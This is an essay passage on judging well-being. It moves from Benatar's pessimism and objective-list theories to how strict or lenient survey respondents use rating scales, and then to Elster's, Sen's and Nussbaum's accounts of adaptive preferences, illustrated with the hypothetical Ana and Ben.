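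Mill also relies on people's preferences to decide which pleasures are better. He asks those who know both kinds, and if they disagree, he goes with the majority. If most people who have both written books and raised children would give up the books first, a writer who wouldn't is outvoted. Sumner's mocking list, as Badhwar quotes it, also includes Mill's "competent judges."

### Benatar's higher standard

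The philosopher David Benatar sets a much higher standard than Ana does. In his essay *No life is good*, for Philosophy Press, he accepts that some lives are better than others but denies that any are good. Billions of people disagree, but he argues that their judgements of their own lives are unreliable, as he had argued at length in *Better never to have been* (2006).

He relies on several findings from psychology. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* explains that people remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect too much of the future, a tendency known as the Pollyanna Principle. Most people also think their lives are better than average. People get used to misfortune, and some studies suggest that those who become paraplegic are about as happy a year later as they were before. People also judge their lives against other people's, so they overlook the bad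 things that all lives share.

Benatar adds that there is a lot to overlook, including hunger, tiredness, boredom and full bladders. He also argues that bad things are more powerful than good ones. Chronic pain is common, but he thinks there is no such thing as chronic pleasure. A stroke can destroy in minutes what someone took a lifetime to learn. Almost no one would accept an hour of the worst pain in exchange for an hour of the greatest pleasure.

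Yet someone could know all this about her life and still call it good. To reject that judgement, Benatar needs a standard, and he bases it on what is possible in principle. He argues that we know almost nothing compared with what there is to know, and that eighty years, some of them frail, is a terrible lifespan compared with a thousand years of youthful vigour.

A natural objection is that we should judge human lives by human standards. Benatar replies that how good a creature's life is and whether a much better life is possible for its kind are separate questions. He imagines a species called *Homo infortunatus*, whose lives contain a few pleasures and a great deal of suffering. Optimists among them might say, perhaps correctly, that anyone with a much better life wouldn't be one of them, but their lives would still be bad.

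Landau (2021), in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives*, answers most of these arguments. He says the optimism psychologists have found is mild, so a life someone calls excellent is probably at least good. He adds that people often don't adapt fully to misfortune, and that the research concerns how people judge themselves, while we can also judge other people's lives. This last point is a weaker reply to the argument about comparison, because if everyone overlooks the same hardships in their own lives, they may well overlook them in their neighbours' lives too.

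Landau also points out that lives with many pleasures and only a few mild pains can be good even if pain is, unit for unit, more powerful than pleasure. Benatar claims that people have more unfulfilled desires than fulfilled ones. Landau responds with the example of Thomas Edison, who reportedly failed more than nine thousand times before he developed a working battery. Each failure frustrated a desire, but those desires were minor, and he got what he mainly wanted. The same might be true of Ana if thirty publishers reject her novel and the next one accepts it.

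Landau notes that when we set a standard for human life, we can imagine worse lives as well as better ones. We could have lived for a thousand years, or for several minutes. We could have known everything, or as little as a worm. Benatar anticipates this and says that even the cleverest people are closer to knowing nothing than to knowing everything. Landau replies that distance from the extremes is the wrong measure. Warren Buffett isn't poor, even though he owns far less than half of the world's wealth and is therefore closer to owning nothing than to owning everything.

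The Buffett example shows that "enough" isn't a point on a scale from nothing to everything. But Landau doesn't say what makes a life good enough either. He describes people with close relationships, interesting work and reasonable health, and relies on readers to agree that their lives are good. Most readers will agree, but Ana might not.

The evidence about optimism can't settle which standard to use, because it concerns whether people see their lives accurately. Two people could remember every toothache correctly and still disagree about when a life is bad. *Homo infortunatus* shows that a hardship can count against a life even if everyone shares it, but not that a life is bad unless it approaches the best imaginable one. A standard far below perfection would also count the lives of the infortunati as bad.

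Benatar concludes that people shouldn't have children. Whether a new life would be good enough clearly matters when deciding whether to have a child, but it matters much less when comparing people who already exist. If Benatar is right, neither Ana nor Ben has a good life, but one could still have a better life than the other.

### Goods that leave a person cold

A list may also include things that a particular person doesn't care about. Railton's complaint about "alienated" accounts of a person's good applies here, and Heathwood supports it with the example of Doualy, who reads a philosopher's list of goods, finds knowledge on it, and dutifully takes a course in medieval Japanese history. She learns a lot, but it never interests her or proves useful. Heathwood thinks this knowledge does her no good.

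Fletcher replies that every good on his list involves some positive attitude. Friends are fond of each other, and people who achieve something were aiming at it. Heathwood's Ira, who kept up friendships only because he had been told to, perhaps never had any real ones. Since all six of Fletcher's goods include such attitudes, they seem to meet Heathwood's requirement, so that requirement alone gives us no reason to prefer a subjective theory to Fletcher's list.

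Reichlin, who sides with Fletcher, sees a gap in this reply, since a man can want his friend to be happy without ever having wanted friendship. Reichlin relies instead on the claim that most people come to value the goods on his list once they experience them. A shy person talked into making friends, for example, may be glad of it later. This often happens, but it didn't happen to Ira. Reichlin accepts that a few reasonable people will never value some of the goods, but holds that the goods are good for them anyway. Someone convinced by Ira's case will think this only repeats the problem.

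On hybrid theories, something adds to a person's well-being only if it is worthwhile and the person responds favourably to it. Badhwar holds that relationships, achievements and beauty are valuable whether or not a given person enjoys them, but that they become part of his well-being only if he enjoys them, finds them fulfilling or otherwise regards them favourably. On this view, someone with bad values lacks well-being even if he enjoys living by them.

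On a view like this, low demands can't make a worthless thing good for Ben, but high demands might stop a worthwhile thing from being good for Ana. Suppose she publishes a collection of stories that critics rightly admire, and she thinks it isn't good enough. If she has to be satisfied with the book to benefit from it, she doesn't benefit. A more plausible view would require only that she care about writing well. She can rank a life with the book above a life without it and still wish the book were better. A hybrid theorist who accepts this weaker requirement can respect what Ana values without letting her aspiration level determine how well off she is.

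Another response is to keep the goods general and let people realise them in different ways. The legal scholar Lewinsohn-Zamir, in *The Objectivity of Well-Being and the Objectives of Property Law*, argues that an objective theory can allow many paths to a good life. Ana might achieve something by writing a novel, and Ben by tending a garden well. Reichlin would include stamp collecting but exclude counting the blades of grass in a park.

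Lewinsohn-Zamir thinks there has to be a limit, and illustrates it with Herman Melville's story of Bartleby, a clerk who answers every request with "I would prefer not to." He gives no reasons, stops working, and starves to death in prison because he prefers not to eat. Although he got what he preferred, it is hard to believe his life went well. But Bartleby is an extreme case, and a list general enough to suit nearly everyone else will often give them little guidance. If the novel and the garden are both achievements, knowing that achievement is good for people doesn't help Ana choose which to spend her evenings on.

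### Applying a list to Ana and Ben

A list is most useful when something other than a person's demands changes. Suppose Ben's friends move away, but he asks for so little company that he still answers 8. If his 8 meets Sumner's two conditions, Sumner has to say that Ben is doing as well as before. Fletcher and Reichlin can say that he has lost something good. If everything else is equal, we can tell without exact weights that he is now worse off than Ana.

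Lists can also distinguish publishing the novel from learning to be content without it, even if Ana would answer 8 either way. A hedonist would say the two are equally good for her if they make her equally happy. On Fletcher's list, publication also gives her an achievement, so it is better for her if the other goods stay the same. If she would lose several friends over the novel, the answer again depends on the weights given to achievement and friendship.

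If the city has one retraining place for whichever of Ana and Ben is worse off, it can use a list to compare their friendships, their health, and how much they enjoy their days. But if it offered a place to everyone whose life isn't yet good enough, it would need a threshold. Both of them would probably qualify under Ana's standard and neither under Ben's, and nothing in the lists determines which standard to use.

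## Reading survey answers from strict and lenient judges

The city could compare Ana's and Ben's friendships, health and daily moods if someone collected the details. More often it will have only Ana's 5 and Ben's 8. Ana's lower number might mean that her life is going worse, that she asks more of life, or that she marks strictly. Researchers have concentrated on strict marking because it is plainly a fault in the measurement.

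### Intercepts and slopes

Economists call the way a person turns a judgement into a number her reporting function. The simplest version is a straight line:

report = intercept + slope × judgement

The judgement is how satisfied the person really is, on a scale common to everyone, so it already reflects her aspiration level. If Ana and Ben both judge their lives at 7 and both have a slope of 1, Ana will answer 5 if her intercept is −2, and Ben will answer 8 if his is 1.

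Differences in slope matter when people's lives change. Suppose instead that Ana has an intercept of −5.5 and a slope of 1.5, while Ben has an intercept of 4.5 and a slope of 0.5. At a judgement of 7, Ana still answers 5 and Ben still answers 8. If both judgements then rise to 9, Ana answers 8 and Ben answers 9. Anyone comparing the two surveys would think Ana had gained three times as much as Ben.

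To estimate intercepts and slopes, an investigator needs Ana and Ben to rate something that is the same for both, or to each give several comparable ratings.

### Rating the same thing

In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and three colleagues proposed a method called anchoring vignettes, in which people rate themselves and then rate invented characters on the same scale. For example, a vignette might describe Carla, who has a steady job, a bad back and two close friends. If Ana gives Carla's life a 4 and Ben gives it a 7, the difference seems to come from how they use the scale, since both are rating the same life. If Ana then rates her own life 5 and Ben rates his 8, each is one point above Carla, so measuring their ratings relative to hers removes the three-point gap between them.

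King and his colleagues had to assume that each person uses the scale in the same way for herself as for the characters, and that everyone sees a character's situation as equally good, apart from random error. *Do Danes and Italians rate life satisfaction in the same way*, a study of older people in ten European countries, found that differences in scale use explained much of the raw difference in satisfaction between countries. Correcting for them moved Denmark from first place to fifth. When the economist Arie Kapteyn and colleagues applied vignettes to satisfaction with income, a difference between Americans and the Dutch vanished.

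The economist Angus Deaton doubts that people are rating the same thing. A healthy person may be unable to imagine a bad back, and a lonely one may assume that Carla rarely sees her two friends. He points out that this can be checked, because someone whose situation matches the vignette should give the character the same rating as herself.

Vignettes have another drawback when people demand different things of life. Ana may give Carla a 4 because she thinks anyone should want more than a steady job and two friends. The correction then removes the effect of Ana's high aspirations along with any strict marking. But if she demands more only of herself, she will rate Carla as Ben does, and the correction will leave the effect of her aspirations in her score. Two people who are equally dissatisfied with their own lives could therefore get different corrected scores, depending on whether they apply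 their standards to others.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked people to rate things nobody has aspirations for: how dark a circle was, how curved a line was, and how large a region was on a fictional continent. They also used vignettes on narrow matters, such as how well a person remembers things. Each respondent answered 18 of these calibration questions, half visual and half vignettes, on a slider from 0 to 100, along with 33 questions about well-being. The main sample was 3,358 Americans recruited in 2022 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks.

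People who rated the visual items higher also rated their own lives slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.12. The correlation was 0.39 for the vignettes, but this may be partly because people read their own circumstances into them. Benjamin and colleagues had told respondents to imagine that everything else in their lives stayed the same.

In estimates from the calibration questions, the intercepts had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95 per cent of the slopes lay between 0.4 and 1.6. The intercepts were measured near 60 on the slider, where differences in slope have little effect. People's answers also contained a lot of error. The error from slips and other quirks of the particular answer had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the error from how people perceived the thing they were rating had a standard deviation of about 7.

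A gap like Ana and Ben's would be 30 points on the slider. Among pairs of people who both judged their lives at about 60, on these figures, differences in intercept alone would put the answers of fewer than one pair in a hundred that far apart. With errors included, it would happen in roughly one pair in four, assuming that people make errors of the same size about their lives as about circles. So the investigator should ask Ana and Ben again next month before he blames Ana's strictness, because most of the error from slips doesn't recur.

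The correction barely changed Benjamin and colleagues' estimates of how life satisfaction relates to 29 characteristics, including income, age and marriage, but it changed the estimates for anxiety more. Average life satisfaction was near 70 on the slider, where most groups use the scale similarly, while average freedom from anxiety was near 55, where they use it differently. The correction also cut the variance in people's well-being by more than half, though about four-fifths of that drop came from removing error and the rest from removing differences in scale use.

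A check on height suggests that the correction works. People rated their own height from 0 to 100 and also gave it in feet and inches. Before correction, a rise of one standard deviation in height in feet and inches went with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in the rating. After correction, the figure was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The method assumes that people, on average, rate their lives in the same way as they rate circles and vignettes, but they may not. Across 60 kinds of calibration question in a follow-up survey, general habits accounted for only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use, and the rest depended on what was being rated. Someone could be generous about circles and hard on lives. Calibration questions about lives would reveal this, but they bring back the problems with vignettes. Benjamin and colleagues also assume that everyone ranks the things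 they rate in the same order. They admit this may fail for life satisfaction, because people weigh the parts of a life differently.

The method also can't correct Ana's answer of 5. Even with 18 questions, one person's estimated intercept had a typical standard error of about 4 points, and correcting her answer would also mean dividing by an equally uncertain slope. Knowing her age, income and other personal characteristics would hardly help, because these explained only 7 per cent of the variation in intercepts and 14 per cent in slopes. Benjamin and colleagues instead correct averages and other statistics for whole groups.

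The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), an evaluation of the paper, describes it as an interim version with a revision forthcoming. One of the two reviewers, the well-being researcher Caspar Kaiser, called the method a major innovation but said it needed more diverse and reliable samples.

### Rating one's own life twice

Investigators can also compare Ana with herself instead of with Ben. Suppose she answers 5 for two years, takes the retraining course, and then answers 7 for two years. If her intercept stays the same, it cancels out of the two-point rise. Economists who survey the same people every year use a version of this method called fixed effects, which removes whatever is constant about each person. Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, mention that in some data sets, using fixed effects changes whether researchers find that happiness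 dips in middle age and then recovers.

But if Ana's life has consistently gone worse than Ben's, fixed effects remove that difference too. The method may show that the course helped her, but not that she needed it more than he did. It also doesn't correct for people's scores rising by different amounts for the same improvement in their lives, so a two-point rise for Ana may not be twice the improvement of a one-point rise for Ben.

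A person's intercept can also change over time. Benjamin and colleagues asked 2,472 of their respondents the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later. About 55 per cent of the variation in intercepts persisted, as did 89 per cent of the variation in slopes. If marking habits shift that much in seven weeks, following the same people for years will only partly correct for them.

One way to detect such shifts is to ask people how satisfied they were in the past. Suppose a man judges his life at 7 and reports 7, and then his wife dies. The next year he judges his life at 4 but, having become one point more lenient, reports 5. The survey records a fall of two points when the real fall was three. If the interviewer also asks how satisfied he was last year, he will say 8, because he now applies his more lenient scale to the past. The difference between that 8 and the 7 he gave at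 the time reveals the shift, and the fall from 8 to 5 matches the real fall of three points.

In *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, Kaiser (2021) used British survey data that followed the same people over time. Events that made people more satisfied typically also made them stricter in rating their satisfaction, while events that made them less satisfied made them more lenient. Unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects on how people used the scale. Raw answers would therefore tend to understate how much such events matter.

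The correction requires people to remember last year's satisfaction accurately and to rate it on this year's scale. The widower might say 8 because grief makes the past look better than it was. In the first four waves of a large German survey, people rated both their present satisfaction and their satisfaction a year earlier, and their remembered ratings correlated at only 0.5 with those they had given at the time. Either shifting scales or poor memory could explain that. In a seminar at the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, Alberto Prati presented an analysis of more than 27,000 people who, over 12 years of a British survey, reported whether they were more or less satisfied than the year before. Their answers often conflicted with their yearly ratings. He concluded that the satisfaction scale couldn't account for all of the conflicts and that some came from biased recall.

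### When the scale moves with the life

Scale norming is a change over time in what the points on a person's scale mean to her, including its top and bottom. If a survey defines 10 as the best possible life, her standard for a 10 depends on what she thinks is possible. That standard may rise as she sees more of the world.

New Zealand gives some visas to Tongans by lottery, so the economist Steven Stillman and colleagues could compare winners with losers. They asked both groups to place themselves on a ten-step ladder with the poorest people at the bottom and the rich at the top. The winners who had moved had much higher incomes but placed themselves no higher than the people still in Tonga. However, they placed themselves three-quarters of a step above where they had stood before leaving. They had probably met richer people in New Zealand and raised their standard for the top step.

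Memory could mislead here too. In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross described students who took a study skills course that didn't help them. After the course, they remembered their old skills as worse than they had rated them before it, apparently because they assumed the course must have helped. The migrants may have made the same assumption about moving, but their incomes had risen, so their sense of improvement was at least partly right.

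Another experiment makes bad memory a less likely explanation. Researchers asked 278 master's students to graph their life satisfaction over the past ten years. The students also gave two separate ratings, one of their satisfaction now and one as they would have rated it ten years ago. The graphs rose by 2.6 points on average, but the ratings rose by only 1.2. Both relied on the same memories, so the students may have been using one scale for the graph and a different scale for each rating. In a representative sample of 1,050 Australians, the rises were much smaller, at 0.3 for the graphs and 0.1 for the ratings, so the large gap among the students may be typical only of people whose lives are changing fast.

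Scale norming may help to explain the Easterlin paradox. In the 1970s the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that countries did not become happier as they became richer. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in 2008 with evidence that happiness tends to rise with economic development, both between countries and over time. They accepted that the United States was an exception and suggested that growing inequality was the reason.

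Suppose a country's average judgement rises from 6 to 7 to 8 over three decades, while the average intercept falls from 1 to 0 to −1. With a slope of 1, the average report is 7 every time, so the survey doesn't show that growth has made people more satisfied.

Easterlin explained the flat line differently. He thought people judge their happiness against that of their peers, so if everyone's income rises, nobody feels better off. On this account, aspirations have risen with incomes and the underlying judgement has stayed at 7. The reports are the same under either explanation. If Easterlin is right, people might prefer their new lives to their old ones without being more satisfied.

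Kaiser found that respondents became stricter as they became more satisfied, which makes scale norming plausible. But growth is slow and shared, unlike losing a job. To hide a rise of one point out of ten, the average intercept would have to fall by 10 points on a 0–100 slider, more than the standard deviation Benjamin and colleagues found between people. That is a large change, but perhaps not impossible over several decades.

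### Averages on an uneven scale

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, comparing groups would require an assumption about how far apart the answers are. Suppose that in one district 10 per cent say they are not too happy, 80 per cent pretty happy and 10 per cent very happy. In another district the shares are 30, 30 and 40 per cent. If the answers count as 0, 1 and 2, the second district is happier, with an average of 1.1 against 1.0. If they count as 0, 1.5 and 2, the first district is happier, with 1.4 against 1.25. Both scorings keep the answers in the same order, and the survey provides no evidence about which scoring is right.

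People who give the same answer may also differ, since some who answer "pretty happy" will be close to "very happy" and others close to "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019) work out when a survey can rank the average happiness of two groups without assuming how happiness varies among people who give the same answer. With three possible answers, nobody in the happier group can choose the lowest, nobody in the other group can choose the highest, and the share of the happier group choosing the highest must at least equal the share of the other group choosing the middle. Real groups are unlikely ever to meet these conditions.

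Researchers usually assume that happiness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. That settles the ranking only if happiness is equally spread out in both groups. Otherwise, replacing each person's happiness h with exp(ch), for some positive number c, stretches the top of the scale. A group with mean μ and standard deviation σ then has the average

exp(cμ + ½c²σ²)

The spread now adds to the average. Suppose that, on the original scale, one group has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. With c = 1, the first group's average is about 2.28 and the second's is about 2.51, so their order reverses, as it does for any c above about 0.51. Stretching the bottom of the scale instead favours the group with less spread.

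Bond and Lang apply such transformations to nine well-known findings and reverse the standard results. If happiness is normally distributed, both its average and its spread fell as incomes grew in American surveys from 1973 to 2006. Because the spread fell, stretching the bottom of the scale raises average happiness in the richer years relative to the poorer ones. With enough stretching, average happiness rises with income, and the Easterlin paradox disappears. The rise becomes statistically significant at the 5 per cent level when happiness is slightly more skewed than American incomes are, but in the opposite direction, with the long tail among the unhappy. Nigeria ranks as the happiest of 59 countries when they stretch the top of the scale and the least happy when they stretch the bottom.

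They also tested the hypothesis that different groups use the scale in the same way, wherever a survey offered enough possible answers, and rejected it every time. The test assumes a normal distribution or one of the stretched versions, so it doesn't show exactly how groups differ. But the results cast doubt on the comparisons even for someone confident about the shape of the distribution.

Other economists have tried to reduce this problem. Some compare medians, since stretching the scale doesn't change which group's middle person is happier. Medians wouldn't show which of the two districts is happier without further assumptions, because the middle person in both says she is pretty happy. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer use how long people take to answer. Someone close to the line between two answers tends to take longer, so response times help show where people stand within each answer.

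*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025, revised June 2026), the newest reply, examines how uneven people's scales are. It measures unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by the largest value that standard deviation could have. The result is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. In the example of the two districts, the ranking reverses once the measure passes 0.2, when the step from not too happy to pretty happy takes up more than 60 per cent of the scale.

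Kaiser and Lepinteur ran new experiments on how people use such scales and found that most departures from equal gaps were small. They then reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. About 25 per cent of the results would change sign under some plausible transformation, and about 60 per cent would if any transformation that preserves the order of the answers is allowed. Precise results held up much better, and about 95 per cent of those originally significant at the 0.1 per cent level remained significant at the 5 per cent level under any such transformation.

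This is a good answer to the suggestion that happiness surveys can't show anything, but a quarter is still a large share of results to be reversible. The ratio between two effects is also less secure than the sign of either one. Kaiser and Lepinteur find that estimates of how much income would make up for unemployment can vary substantially even when the steps on the answer scale are only mildly uneven. Similarly, when Bond and Lang assumed normal distributions, they found that a one-point rise in unemployment did 1.7 times as much harm as a one-point rise in inflation, but modestly stretching the top of the scale made the two equally harmful.

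Fairly even gaps also don't make one person's answers comparable with another's. In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) used long interviews to examine how people arrive at their answers. They argue from these interviews that we can't simply assume that people use the scale evenly, or that answers are comparable between people and over time.

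When comparing Ana's and Ben's scores, uneven steps on the scale matter less than how strictly each of them judges. If they use the scale alike, Ben's 8 is above Ana's 5 however uneven the steps are. The size of the steps matters when the city has to weigh one person's gain against another's. Raising Ana from 5 to 7 would do more good than raising Ben from 8 to 9 if the steps are equal, but not if the last few steps are much larger than the others.

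### The part that scale use doesn't explain

Suppose repeated surveys and many calibration questions show that Ana marks one point too low and Ben one point too high. Correcting for this changes their answers from 5 and 8 to 6 and 7. Ana really is less satisfied than Ben, but by one point instead of three.

To find out why, the investigator can ask Ana and Ben what each would count as a good enough life, and whether either would rather have the other's. If Ana envies Ben for his interesting colleagues and he wouldn't trade places with her, her life may be going worse in a way that the outside measures missed. If neither would trade, and Ana says that a good enough life would have to include a published novel, the remaining point probably comes from her higher aspiration level.

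Some economists would remove that point as well, by comparing how people rank lives instead of how satisfied they are. But they would need a different reason from the one for correcting strict marking. Ana's strictness is no evidence of how her life is going, but her aspirations affect how satisfied she is, which on a theory like Sumner's bears on how well off she is. The city can learn how Ana uses numbers by showing her grey circles, but not whether wanting a novel makes her the worse off of the two.

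## Deciding whether low demands can be trusted

Ana's answer may be lower because her aspirations are high, and Ben's may be higher because his are low. Suppose that at sixteen Ben wanted to be an architect. His school didn't teach the subjects he needed, his parents couldn't pay for the training, and within a year or two he had stopped wanting it. He now says that architects work too hard and that an office job suits him better. When the careers adviser offers him the free retraining place, which is in building design, he turns it down.

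Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what is available, as Ben's did when he stopped wanting what he couldn't have. If deprived people generally learn to want little, their contentment is poor evidence that their lives are going well, and a government that relies on it may give the most deprived people the least help. This argument has probably done more than any other to discredit measures of satisfaction. Jon Elster, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum all make it, but they disagree about what is wrong with such preferences.

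### Elster's fox

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In his 1982 essay *Sour grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster asks why people's wants should guide social choices if the limits on their options have already shaped those wants. Judged by his preferences, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, but he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them.

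Elster objects that the fox's preference isn't autonomous. Wanting what one can't have is painful, and the fox's wants changed without his awareness to relieve the pain. Someone who notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and deliberately trains herself to want less, as the Stoics advised, may end up wanting as little as the fox but remain autonomous. Elster thinks the results often differ too. After several women reject him, a man who adapts unconsciously will typically dwell on their defects, while one who deliberately changes his wants will typically cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Unconscious adaptation also tends to leave people meeker than their circumstances require.

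Elster also separates adaptation from learning. A farm worker who moves to the city may come to prefer city life. If he prefers it because he has learned what it is like, he will probably still prefer it after he goes back to the farm. If he has only got used to it, going back will reverse his preference.

Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. He supposes that it gave people new wants faster than it satisfied them. These numbers for total satisfaction fit his assumptions:

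| | Village life | Early industry | Later, richer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| With village wants | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| With industrial wants | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The villagers start with a satisfaction of 7 and think they have the best of the three lives. When industry arrives, their wants change and their satisfaction falls to 5, though they would now be miserable if they went back. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must say they should have stayed in the village. One who uses only people's rankings gets no answer, because the villagers ranked the village above industry before the change and below it afterwards. Elster thinks the change may still have been good, because people stopped fitting their wants to their poverty, and a gain in autonomy can sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction. He points out that we don't want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and he thinks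 we shouldn't want people to tranquillise themselves either.

Elster's argument holds only if the frustration comes from new wants and not from false hopes. He discusses a well-known study of American soldiers, which found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. Soldiers in those services may have expected too much, or they may have begun to want something they had not let themselves want before. Elster allows that a utilitarian might ignore frustration from a mistaken expectation, but not frustration from a more ambitious want.

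### Sen's widows and Nussbaum's brick worker

The economist Amartya Sen is more concerned with the deprivation that contentment can hide than with how the contentment arose. He writes that someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter can still be happy if she has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies" (quoted by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*).

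Sen's best-known evidence is a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Nussbaum gives the figures in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of *Women and Human Development*. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent called their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, and none chose "indifferent". Yet Indian widows tend to be especially short of food and medical care, so it is hard to believe they were much healthier than the widowers.

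The survey doesn't show why the answers differed. The widows may have expected less of their health, used the word "ill" only for serious conditions, or thought it improper to complain. Nussbaum adds that people used to being looked after may be unusually discontented once their carer is gone, so the widowers' high demands may explain some of the gap. But Sen only needs to conclude that these answers are a bad guide to people's health, and any of these explanations would support that.

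Nussbaum's own examples are about injustice. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. Her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children and did the housework. She didn't think any of this was wrong. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

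Elster's account doesn't fit these women well, because they had never wanted what they lacked. Nussbaum argues that accepting it would also mean condemning too many other people. Children give up wanting to fly like birds, and she herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. Those wants faded without any deliberate plan because they couldn't be satisfied, and nobody is worse off. Nussbaum thinks that explaining why Jayamma's case is different requires an account of what people have a right to expect. In her political theory, a habitual preference for going without one of her central capabilities doesn't count, but an equally habitual preference for having it does.

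### Three tests

If some low demands are sensible and others are distorted, the careers adviser needs a way to tell them apart. He could ask how Ben's preference formed, whether Ben would keep it if he had better information and more options, or whether what Ben prefers is bad for him.

How a preference formed is hard to discover, since people don't usually notice the process. Elster admits that he can't define an autonomous want, but he suggests some signs. If Ben had been free to become an architect and had known it, his distaste for architecture couldn't have come from lack of opportunity. Elster also tentatively proposes a condition on how a person's rankings may change when her options do:

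if x P₁ y, then not y P₂ x

Here P₁ and P₂ mean "is strictly preferred to" before and after the change. A fox who gives up on grapes may become indifferent between raspberries and strawberries. But if he used to prefer raspberries, losing the grapes gives him no reason to start preferring strawberries. People also reverse their rankings when they learn something, so a reversal should be treated as a reason to look more closely rather than as proof of adaptation. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, attributes the loss of autonomy to "covert influence", where the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. Ben could hardly go on believing that architecture is a bad career if he knew he believed it only because he couldn't have it.

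The adviser could give Ben facts and real alternatives and see whether he changes his mind, instead of looking into the past. Elster considers letting people try out new ways of life without committing themselves, but he worries that this would harm their character. In his example, someone who had spent every second year of her childhood in the country would choose between town and country with more knowledge but less substance as a person. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, relies on the person's own appraisal. As the philosopher Hugh Breakey explains the proposal, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, however she came by it. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, looks at the options a person has rather than the one she prefers. We can then object to what the kiln offers Jayamma without telling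 her that her mind is deformed.

Wider experience doesn't always settle the question. If the farm worker prefers the country whenever he is in the country and the city whenever he is in the city, trying both won't show which is better for him. Reflection doesn't always settle it either, because Jayamma would have to reflect using values she learned in the same unjust conditions.

We can avoid these difficulties by testing the content of a preference, that is, whether the thing preferred is bad for the person. The philosopher Serene Khader combines this test with the other two. On her definition, as Robeyns reports it, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and if we think she wouldn't have formed it in better ones. Khader warns that outsiders who apply such a test may mistake a lack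 of options for a state of mind, overlook that someone is giving up one good for another, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. For example, a mother who eats last may know that she is hungry but care more that her children eat.

Suppose the adviser arranges for Ben to spend a month in an architect's office and promises to cover all the costs of training. Ben enjoys the month and still declines. He likes finishing work at five, and he would miss his garden. By Elster's signs, his preference is suspect, because he used to rank architecture above office work and reversed the ranking when architecture was out of reach. But he kept the preference after getting information and a real offer, and nothing in it harms his basic flourishing, so it passes the tests of wider options and of content.

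Elster might reply that the month changed Ben's situation. Ben is now free to be an architect and knows it, so lack of opportunity no longer explains why he would rather not be one. If so, a preference with a bad history can become autonomous, which is close to what Bruckner thinks.

The results for Jayamma are nearly the opposite. She did not first want equal pay and then turn against it, so there is no reversal of the kind Elster describes. Her preference fails a test of content at once, if accepting low pay counts as a preference at all. Nobody can see whether it would survive a better offer until she gets one. Ben's answer after a fair trial seems the best guide to a decision about his own career, but it would be wrong to delay a law on equal pay until every worker had complained.

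### Replies to the argument

The philosopher Harriet Baber doubts that the women in Nussbaum's examples have the preferences the argument needs. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She hated the beatings but thought that women had to put up with such things. Baber argues that people like Vasanti have low aspiration levels but ordinary preference orderings. They take the least bad life on offer but would rank better lives higher, so a theory that bases well-being on preferences can say that they are badly off. This is convincing about Vasanti, but it fits the women of Andhra Pradesh less well, since they didn't think anything was wrong with their conditions. Nussbaum does report, however, that once conditions improved they wouldn't have chosen to go back.

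Baber has a different answer for people who really do prefer very little. She holds that a person's well-being depends on satisfying both the preferences she has and those she could easily have had. Suppose a woman can't read and doesn't want to. If she could read, she could train as a health worker, write to her sister, or go on ignoring books as she does now. Baber calls being able to read "fruitful" because it is compatible with satisfying many preferences that the woman might easily come to have. So illiteracy makes her worse off even if she never minds it, and Baber can say this without an objective list.

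Deciding which preferences a person could easily have had is difficult. The more thoroughly a village has taught a woman to want little, the less easily she could have wanted more, and the less her deprivation seems to count. Baber might judge by what other women want once they are free to want it, but then, as with Reichlin's list, the evidence about this woman comes from people unlike her.

Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, also defends a subjective theory. Many subjectivists would replace a deprived person's actual attitudes with those she would have in ideal conditions, such as full autonomy. Lemaire thinks this is a mistake. He argues that an ordinary subjective theory can count her adapted attitudes and still explain why her well-being isn't limited to getting the little she has adapted to want.

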